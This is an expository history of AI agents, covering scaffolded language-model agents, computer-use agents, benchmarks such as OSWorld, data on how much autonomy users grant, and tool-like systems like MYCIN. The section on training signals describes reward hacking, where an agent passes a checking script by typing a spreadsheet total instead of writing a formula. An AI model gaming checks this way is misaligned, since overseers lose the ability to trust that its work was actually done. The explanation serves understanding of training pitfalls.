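One can argue that the pressure to build agents was there all along and one part was missing. The same could be said of any period without agents, which weakens the argument, but in this case researchers identified the missing part in advance. OpenAI reported the exploration problem on the day it launched Universe, and Liu and colleagues explained it in detail before GPT-2 existed. Both found that knowledge from people helped. Language models then supplied such knowledge in bulk, and researchers soon returned to the same tasks. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023) gives a language model written instructions for clicking and typing in an extended version of MiniWoB.

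So delay seems the better description, at least for agents that use computers. People kept wanting such agents, but that is a weaker kind of pressure than the claim depends on. Demand didn't make reinforcement learning from scratch work, and further progress required a technique developed for predicting text.

The earlier and later work also involved some of the same people. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, in 2025. Casey Chu, who worked on it, told an interviewer that the project went back to around 2017 and that its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder. This is good evidence that OpenAI never gave up its original goal, which makes ChatGPT agent poor evidence of independent convergence.

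## Language models wrapped in agent programs, 2021 to 2024

At first people used GPT-3 by typing a prompt and reading the reply, and the model kept no record of earlier prompts. Between 2021 and 2024 developers turned such models into agents, mostly by writing scaffolds around them rather than retraining them. A scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model a control loop, memory and access to other programs.

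### The scaffold loop

The scaffold puts the task and a list of permitted actions into a prompt, and the model continues the text by naming an action. The scaffold carries out that action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

```
prompt = instructions + worked examples + task
repeat at most N times:
    output = model(prompt)
    action = read_action(output)
    if action is "finish": return its answer
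    result = execute(action)
    prompt = prompt + output + result
return "no answer"
```

The model only produces text. The scaffold treats that text as a command and runs the search or opens the file. The growing prompt also serves as the agent's memory, because the model retains nothing between calls.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used a loop of this kind to answer questions using Wikipedia. The model could search for a page and see its first five sentences, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. Before each action it also wrote a "thought", a line of reasoning that was added to the prompt but had no effect outside it. The table follows one of six examples that the researchers wrote by hand and put in the prompt to show the model how to handle new questions. The question in this example is about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the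 Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into.

| Step | Thought | Action | Result added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area first, then its elevation | Search "Colorado orogeny" | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | The eastern sector is not mentioned yet | Look up "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | The elevation of the High Plains is needed | Search "High Plains" | The name refers to two different regions |
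| 4 | The one in the United States is meant | Search "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | This answers the question | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | |

A list of searches written in advance would have failed at the third step, because the name's ambiguity is not apparent from the question.

### WebGPT: a browser for GPT-3

Less than a year before ReAct, OpenAI connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) let the model search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages. At each step the scaffold gave the model a new summary of the question and the current page, and the model could use only the earlier work recorded in that summary. After at most 100 actions, the model wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

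Unlike most scaffolds, WebGPT required retraining the language model. GPT-3 had not learned the format of valid commands, so the team trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest.

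Human judges preferred these answers 56 percent of the time over those of the people who had made the recordings, and 69 percent of the time over the highest-voted answers on a Reddit forum. The first result is more informative, as the team points out, because both sides gave references and followed the same instructions, whereas people on the forum often want a simplified explanation. WebGPT as a whole was a tool with a small agent inside it, since it had a control loop but could do little more than read web pages, and its users received an answer with references.

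### SayCan: choosing among a robot's skills

Asked for help with a spilled drink, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the room does not have one. Google researchers addressed this problem with SayCan, which controlled a mobile robot with one arm in an office kitchen. As Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, explain, SayCan did not let the model write an action freely. The robot had a fixed list of skills with short descriptions, such as "pick up the sponge", and SayCan gave each of them a score:

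score = P(description | instruction) × P(success | current state)

The first factor was the probability that the language model, Google's PaLM, assigned to the description as the next step. The second came from a separate network trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 when it failed, so its estimate of the expected reward was also an estimate of the chance of success. Suppose PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but no sponge is in view, so the chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the factors gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. SayCan added the chosen step to the prompt and repeated the procedure until "done" had the highest score.

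On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84 percent of the time, and the robot completed the task 74 percent of the time. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. Without the second factor, SayCan planned correctly only 67 percent of the time. Replacing PaLM with an older model about a quarter of its size, with the same robot and skills, cut completed tasks in the mock kitchen from 74 to 61 percent. This is fairly direct evidence that a better language model improves an agent of this design.

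The gap between planning and execution that had troubled the Shakey team persisted in SayCan. When the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned correctly for all 21 test requests, but the robot completed only a third of them. SayCan also received no feedback on whether a skill had worked, so it could only estimate what was possible next from the robot's current situation. A later Google system added this feedback.

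### What reasoning added to acting

ReAct also used PaLM, and tested whether thoughts and actions worked better together than separately. One baseline reasoned step by step without searching, and another acted without writing thoughts. The factual tests were HotpotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia passages, and FEVER, which has claims to check. The others were ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates in percent, using the best of several trials for ALFWorld.

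| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | | |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Earlier systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

Thoughts helped most on tasks with many steps. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone, and both were far behind specialized systems. On WebShop, ReAct saw a single example and still beat a competitor trained on more than 10,000 shopping instructions, which supports the argument that earlier web agents had lacked prior knowledge. Human experts did much better than either, completing 59.6 percent of the tasks.

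Yao and colleagues also read 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from ReAct and 50 from a model that only reasoned. Invented facts accounted for 56 percent of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. But 47 percent of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, which often involved repeating the same thought and action. Using each method as a fallback for the other gave better results than either alone.

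*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. It attributes performance on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the test problems, and finds that even using synonyms in the examples could hurt the results. If this is right, the thoughts mattered less than they seemed to, though an agent would still need the loop to act on what it observed.

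### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on March 14, 2023. About two weeks later, Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, published Auto-GPT. Around the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, described a similar program and soon released a short version called BabyAGI. Auto-GPT gained more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within about a month, making it one of the fastest-growing projects in the site's history.

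An Auto-GPT user typed in a few goals, and the program repeatedly prompted the model for a command, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code. By default it waited for the user to approve each command, but a "continuous mode" let it run commands without approval. BabyAGI kept a list of tasks. It used one call to the model to do the first task, another to create new tasks from the result, and a third to put the list in order. The first public version was little more than 100 lines of code, and it could only generate text about a task, not carry it out.

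These programs are better evidence of convergence pressure than Shakey was. Within weeks, people outside the large laboratories had turned an already successful tool into an agent, although no military agency or other customer had asked them to. They needed only a short program and a paid OpenAI account. But starring a project on GitHub takes one click, so the star counts are evidence of curiosity rather than regular use.

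Users soon reported that the agents got stuck in loops, drifted from their goals and ran up bills without finishing. The designs had at least three weaknesses, but it's hard to say how much each contributed because most of the evidence is anecdotal. The first was that the chance of failure grew with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a 20-step task about 36 percent of the time and a 50-step task about 8 percent.

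Memory was another problem, because the standard version of GPT-4 could handle only about 6,000 words at once and a scaffold had to drop or condense older steps. Once the record of a failed attempt was gone, the model could easily propose the same thing again. The agents also had no reliable way to tell when they were finished. BabyAGI created new tasks after every result, and its list could grow faster than the program worked through it. A better scaffold could ease all these problems, but the error rate at each step depended mainly on the model.

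### Voyager's stored skills

In May 2023, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), researchers at Nvidia and several universities, published a more controlled test of Auto-GPT. They built Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players explore, gather materials and make tools. Voyager's only fixed goal was to discover as many different things as possible. GPT-4 proposed each task based on what the agent owned and what it had already managed to do.

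GPT-4 then wrote a short program for the task. The scaffold ran the program in the game and returned any errors and other feedback, such as a message that two more planks were needed. A separate call to GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete and, if not, suggested corrections. After four failed rounds, Voyager moved on to another task. When a program succeeded, Voyager stored it in a skill library, indexed by a description of what it did. For each new task, Voyager retrieved the five most relevant programs. Complicated skills could call simpler ones.

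The Voyager team rewrote Auto-GPT and ReAct for Minecraft and gave each system three runs of up to 160 rounds of prompting. ReAct never made even a wooden tool. Auto-GPT took an average of 135 rounds to make iron tools, while Voyager took 21. Voyager also made a diamond tool in one of its three runs.

In a second test, the agents started in a new world with nothing and attempted four unfamiliar tasks three times each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and Auto-GPT in none. When Wang and colleagues gave Auto-GPT access to Voyager's library, it succeeded in four attempts. Voyager without its library still succeeded in 11, though it usually took longer. The library therefore made Voyager faster, but most of its advantage over Auto-GPT in this test must have had another source, probably Voyager's checking of its own work. The test was small, and Voyager's makers wrote the version of Auto-GPT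 they tested. Voyager also received information about the game as text, so it did not have to interpret images.

### SWE-agent and the value of a good interface

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 popular Python projects. A system has to change the project's code so that certain tests pass. The best earlier system retrieved relevant files, put them into one prompt and asked the model for a fix, and it solved 3.8 percent of the problems. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, put GPT-4 Turbo in a ReAct-style loop with commands designed for the model and solved 12.5 percent.

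SWE-agent was built on the idea that a language model is a new kind of computer user and needs its own interface. It showed at most 100 lines of a file at a time and let the model replace a range of lines with a single command. It rejected edits that introduced certain errors, such as faulty syntax, and asked the model to try again. To keep the prompt short, it reduced all but the last five command outputs to one line each. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results on a subset of 300 problems.

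| Set-up | Problems solved | Average cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with retrieved files | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary Linux command line | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| Loop with SWE-agent's commands | 18.0% | $1.67 |

Every row used the same model, so the results separate the effect of the loop from that of the interface. Letting the model act and observe roughly quadrupled its success rate, and the better commands raised it by a further 64 percent. The loop also cost more than ten times as much to run, which may explain part of its advantage.

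Features that help people did not always help the model. Yang and colleagues tried a search command that showed matches one at a time, as many text editors do. The model tended to go through every match until it ran out of money or space in the prompt, and its success rate was 12.0 percent, compared with 15.7 percent when it had no special search command.

### CoALA: a description in older terms

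By 2023 developers were using words such as "tool", "memory" and "action" in different ways, which made agents hard to compare. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common framework, CoALA, that took its vocabulary from production systems and from cognitive architectures such as Soar.

Production rules originally rewrote strings of symbols. A rule such as XYZ → XWZ lets a program replace Y with W wherever Y stands between X and Z. A language model that adds a continuation Y to a prompt X can be described by the rule X → XY. Many continuations are possible ("I went to the" might continue with "market" or "beach"), and the model assigns each a probability, P(Y | X). In this sense a language model is a production system with an enormous number of rules that nobody wrote by hand and that are hard to read.

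A set of production rules doesn't determine which rule to apply next, so Soar added memories and a decision cycle to make that choice. CoALA describes scaffolds as doing the same for language models.

| Part | In Soar | In a language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Current perceptions, goals and intermediate results | Data that the scaffold keeps between calls and uses to build each prompt |
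| Episodic memory | Records of past behaviour | Logs of earlier attempts |
| Semantic memory | Facts about the world | Stored documents or conclusions |
| Procedural memory | Production rules | The model's weights and the scaffold's code, including Voyager's skills |

CoALA also divides actions into external ones, such as moving a robot, and internal ones, which retrieve a memory, reason or store new information. In each decision cycle, an agent proposes actions, may evaluate and compare them, and carries one out. SayCan, for example, scored every available skill before choosing, while ReAct proposed only one action and performed it. Neither had any long-term memory apart from the model and code it started with.

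*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference for agent memory but criticizes it for lacking separate rules for facts, which should last until better evidence replaces them, and records of past conversations, which should usually fade. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes that CoALA does not prescribe a mechanism like chunking, which Soar uses to turn the result of a search into a new rule. CoALA is therefore looser than the architectures it borrows from. Two of its four creators had worked on ReAct, so it isn't surprising that ReAct fits it well. Being able to describe scaffolds and older architectures in the same terms also doesn't show whether the builders of scaffolds copied older designs.

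### Which parts lasted

Language-model agents still use the same basic loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", a newer word for much the same thing as a scaffold. The harness still builds prompts, interprets the model's output, calls other programs and tracks the state of the task. Developers have since also trained models specifically to work as agents.

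Open-ended loops in the style of Auto-GPT have fared less well. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes a shift towards workflows in which developers specify the possible stages and the model makes only local decisions, often with human approval required at some points. The generic loop in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) limits the number of steps and checks each proposed action against a policy before executing it. Alenezi relied partly on vendors' descriptions of their own products, which are better evidence of what companies advertise than of how well the products work.

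Developers still have difficulty getting agents to stop at the right point. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, collected 1,575 agent projects from GitHub and analysed 8,710 developer discussions. Problems with ending tasks, including infinite loops, made up 25.6 percent of the reported difficulties, and another quarter concerned performance, such as lost context and memory errors. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. BabyAGI was one of the ten main frameworks in the study, more than two years after its release.

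Specially designed commands may be temporary. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that developers should redesign software for machine users from the start, instead of adding a layer like SWE-agent's to programs made for people.

### Do such agents plan?

An agent can complete a task without planning it, by getting lucky or breaking a rule. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) applied a stricter test. It described 50 tasks in ordinary English, such as stacking blocks or assigning patients to hospital beds. Ten of the tasks were impossible. Each task had a hidden formal model with preconditions and effects for every action, much like those that STRIPS used for Shakey, so a program could check whether every step was legal and whether the plan reached the goal.

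The best system that wrote a complete plan in advance solved 78 percent of the 40 solvable tasks, while the best agent that acted step by step solved only 40 percent. The gap is surprising because an agent could have written a plan first and followed it. Most of the failed runs ended when the agent attempted an illegal action. The agents checked the current state before only about 7 percent of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. The researchers compare them with Kinny and Georgeff's bold robots, which carried out their plans without stopping to reconsider.

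The systems also recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, so they rarely formed the belief that leads a single-minded BDI agent to drop a goal. Adding a second model call to criticize each action did not help, probably because the critic had only the same history as the agent.

The test was harsh because one illegal action ended the attempt, whereas an ordinary program would often return an error message and let the agent try again. The researchers deliberately used models without training in extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a cheaper version of each), so the results are a fair test of what scaffolds added to models of that kind but a poor guide to newer ones. Average success for the step-by-step agents ranged from 5 to 37 percent across models, but only from 19 to 23 percent across scaffolds.

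## Computer-use agents: models trained to act, 2024 to 2026

Auto-GPT and SWE-agent ran an already trained language model in a loop. The model had mostly learned to continue text and answer people, and had little training in noticing failed commands or deciding when to stop. From 2024, the leading developers trained their models for this kind of work with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. Some of these models are computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, an approach OpenAI had tried with Universe in 2016.

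These agents still need a scaffold of ordinary software to capture the screen and carry out the clicks, but their models have been trained inside one.

### From a screenshot to a click

In October 2024, Anthropic announced computer use as a public beta (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Developers had to supply the computer themselves. The programmer Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* that they sent the model text and screenshots of the machine it was to control.

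Suppose a user wants to change the delivery date of an order. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction and a record of earlier steps. The model infers that it must first close a cookie notice covering the "Edit" button, and outputs a command to click at a point 640 pixels from the left and 410 from the top. The scaffold moves the pointer, clicks and takes a new screenshot. If this shows that the notice has gone, the model can click "Edit", and if the click missed and the notice is still there, it can try again. Shakey's doorway routine recovered from a bad approach in much the same way, by rechecking its conditions after each action.

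The screen also shows changes that the agent did not cause. *Claude Controls Computers*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of an email that arrives while the agent is working.

Anthropic chose to teach its model what it called "general computer skills" rather than build a separate connection to each program, according to Jackson (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer*. A model with these skills can use almost any software made for people, but clicking is harder than choosing from a short list of actions. A screen of 1,280 by 800 pixels has about a million points to click, while the Atari games offered at most 18 actions.

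### How a finished task becomes a training signal

To train a model this way, developers need tasks that a program can check. The leading companies publish few details of their own training, but one common method has the model attempt the same task several times from the same starting point. A script inspects the result of each attempt and gives a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training program then compares each attempt with the group's average:

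advantage of an attempt = R − average R of the group

It makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so the most useful tasks are those the model completes some of the time.

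Knowledge from text helps here. An agent that clicks at random and succeeds once in 160,000 attempts would produce a useful group of eight attempts about once in 20,000 groups. A language model that succeeds once in 20 attempts would produce one in about a third of its groups.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so training can reinforce a bad click that the agent later corrected. Over many attempts this should largely even out, because bad clicks are more common in failed attempts. Training also reinforces the correction, which may matter more. For an agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right, correcting four out of five mistakes would raise the chance of finishing a 50-step task from about 8 percent to about 60 percent.

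The weak point is the script that checks the agent's work. If the task is to add up a spreadsheet column and the script checks only the total, an agent that types in the right number gets the same reward as one that writes a formula, even though the typed number won't update when an entry changes. Reinforcement learning favours whatever passes the check, including shortcuts the developers did not intend.

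### Operator, ChatGPT agent and their successors

OpenAI released Operator as a research preview on January 23, 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes Operator's model as combining the image processing of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning. Operator worked in a browser window inside ChatGPT, so users didn't have to provide a computer. According to The Decoder, users could ask it to fill out forms or order groceries, and could run several tasks at once.

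In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with deep research, a product that searched the web and wrote reports, to make ChatGPT agent. The new agent could view web pages as images, read them as text or type commands into a terminal, and its model chose among these methods as it worked.

By 2026 computer use was a standard ability of general-purpose models. R&D World (2026) compared June's leading models in a single table of scores for computer use, programming, web research and academic questions. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented two versions of one model. Fable, the version for all users, has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In testing before the release, the model spent 30 hours writing a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas most of the earlier agents worked toward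 a goal for minutes.

This period is better evidence of convergence pressure than Auto-GPT was. Anyone could write a short scaffold in a weekend, but training a leading model is expensive, and several competing companies devoted part of that effort to making their main models act. They did not decide this independently, though, because they could see what their competitors were doing.

### OSWorld

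The usual test of computer-use agents is OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, built from real programs running on a real operating system. It has 369 tasks. Some came from the researchers and others from forums and tutorials, according to *AgentStore* (2024), which used the benchmark to test a system that combined several agents. Most run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. *Agent S* (2024), another paper on computer-use agents, lists the programs by group:

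- the operating system itself
- office programs for documents, spreadsheets and presentations
- everyday programs (the Chrome browser, an email program and a video player)
- professional programs for writing code and editing images
- workflows that involve more than one program

Each task has an instruction in ordinary English, a set-up procedure and a scoring script written for that task. The procedure puts the computer into a fixed starting state, for example by opening a particular spreadsheet. The agent then works with the mouse and keyboard, and at the end the script checks the state of the computer. An agent can therefore complete the task in any way, and it gets no credit for reporting success if the resulting file is wrong.

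The same arrangement can be used for training, since a script that scores a test can also supply rewards. Universe lacked such scripts for most of its games. OSWorld used handwritten scripts, which are reliable but slow to write, and covering the full range of office work this way would take many more of them.

The table gives success rates in percent. The 2026 figures are for OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark.

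| Date | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best system in the original paper | 12.2 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with more steps allowed | 22.0 |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4 |
| | People | about 72 |

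Claude's first result was a bigger advance than the table shows. The best system in the original paper used a text description of the buttons and menus on the screen, while Claude had only screenshots. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that the next-best system in the screenshot category scored 7.8 percent, so Claude nearly doubled the record.

The human figure comes from the original tasks, so comparing it with 2026 scores is inexact, but the best models score more than ten percentage points above it. Three of the five models in R&D World's table scored between 85.0 and 85.4 percent, so the benchmark no longer separates the leaders well. It also doesn't show how they would do on jobs that take a person days.

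### Programs that write programs

Coding agents developed alongside computer-use agents and are used far more. They mostly work through text commands, so they don't have to find buttons on a screen. Programmers already write automatic tests for their code, and AI developers can use these tests as rewards in training. Mistakes are also usually less serious than in an online shop, because a programmer can usually undo a bad change.

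The October 2024 upgrade that added computer use to Claude also raised its score from 33.4 to 49.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the programming problems used to test SWE-agent. By June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5 percent. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it scored 80.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6 percent.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work changed. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand. They then began copying short pieces from chatbots into their text editors. From 2025 agents edited whole files, and by 2026 they could run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Language models were the core technique throughout, but the early chatbots were tools rather than agents. The company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure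 of its value, but the increase shows that agents have become part of everyday work there.

### The Remote Labor Index

OSWorld tasks are small and have a correct final state. A client who pays for an animation wants something that looks good, which no simple script can check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to complete. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

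The projects include computer-aided design, architecture, graphic design, video and animation. They test whether an agent can carry a job through to a finished product, often with specialized software and several kinds of file, so even good written advice on how to do the job would score nothing.

When the researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The record had risen to only 4.17 percent before an update on July 1, 2026, in which Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent. DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a short item on a Chinese technology news site, reports clear improvement in jewellery design, 2D animation and architectural drawings, though a gap with human designers remained. In November, Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Anthropic's table lists about 21 percent for both Claude Opus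 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The top score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, to 41.3 percent, but the best agent still does worse than the professional on almost six projects out of ten. A client can't tell in advance which ones, so somebody has to inspect the results.

Working as an employee may be harder than completing separate projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. The test covered only one employer and one kind of work, but Epoch's staff knew what they wanted from each task, which outside reviewers of a freelance project may not.

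### How much people let agents do

Benchmarks measure an agent's unrestricted abilities, but in use, its developer and user decide what it is allowed to do. According to InfoQ (2025), Operator could fill out web forms, but OpenAI had it refuse some high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions, and users had to take over to enter passwords.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on authority. Part of it covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default waits for the user to approve each action. Anthropic measured turns, which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

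The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That figure is not directly comparable with turn length, because it measures how long a person would take, and an agent may finish the same work in far less time. METR's tests also allowed no interruptions and had no real consequences.

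The increase was smooth across model releases. If autonomy depended only on what models could do, it should have jumped with each new model. Anthropic therefore thinks that users' growing trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to the product also mattered, and concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but data from its own staff offers some support. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

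Experienced users gave Claude Code more autonomy than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users interrupted in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to stop checking every step in advance and instead watch for problems. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to stay for 750 sessions.

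People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches 35 percent of the time and asked for approval or confirmation only 11 percent of the time.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80 percent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex, probably in part because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

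These figures are estimates, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Anthropic also could not see checks that customers made later. The sample counted individual actions, so it gave extra weight to agents that take many steps. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. At the start of 2026, programming was the only field in which agents clearly had heavy everyday use.

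Products have since made it easier to supervise agents less. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a range from one agent doing one job to a program that turns a backlog into continuous jobs for many agents, with a person stepping in only when something fails. Both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have the features needed for this, though that doesn't show how many people use them.

### Agents in AI laboratories

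AI companies are probably the heaviest users of agents, and they have published more recent figures. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this counts running time and doesn't mean that research went three times faster. A researcher can run several agents at once, and an agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds to the total.

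OpenAI's results from November are more informative about what agents can do alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed three-quarters of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent computing in a day. OpenAI evidently finds the agents useful enough to give them this much work, but their uneven results are a good reason to keep people involved.

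By 2026, AI was writing most of Google's new production code, but it usually wasn't working independently. In April the company reported that AI generated 75 percent of this code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to Blake (2026), in *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*. Engineers had approved all the code counted. In October Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the research process as a whole.

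The following month Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. This may not be a reversal. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, which is compatible with people steering most of the changes. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing progress made since the October report.

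OpenAI's stated aims go further. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

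## AI systems that stayed tools

While researchers were building robots, simulated pilots and game players, most of the AI that businesses and the public used gave answers and left people to act on them. Expert systems, recommendation programs, route planners, translation software and protein-structure predictors are the best-known examples. These examples were chosen because they stayed tools, so they aren't evidence of how often that happens, but the details of each case can suggest why it did. Some were also less purely tools than people commonly think.

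### MYCIN and the meningitis test

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, an expert system that used if-then rules to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections.

MYCIN worked backwards from its possible conclusions. To judge whether a certain bacterium was the cause, it found the rules that could support this, checked their conditions, and asked the doctor for any facts it lacked. Most rules gave only partial support, so each had a certainty factor, a number up to 1. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors a and b, MYCIN combined them:

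combined certainty = a + b(1 − a)

Factors of 0.4 and 0.6 therefore gave 0.76. MYCIN then recommended drugs and doses to cover the likely organisms, taking account of the patient's allergies and other conditions. It could also justify its advice if the doctor asked.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked the cases from hospital records. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student wrote prescriptions from the same summaries MYCIN received, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written which, or that one prescriber was a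 computer program, a precaution missing from an earlier test of MYCIN.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which most raters accepted the treatment | Cases (of 10) in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| The patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
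| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

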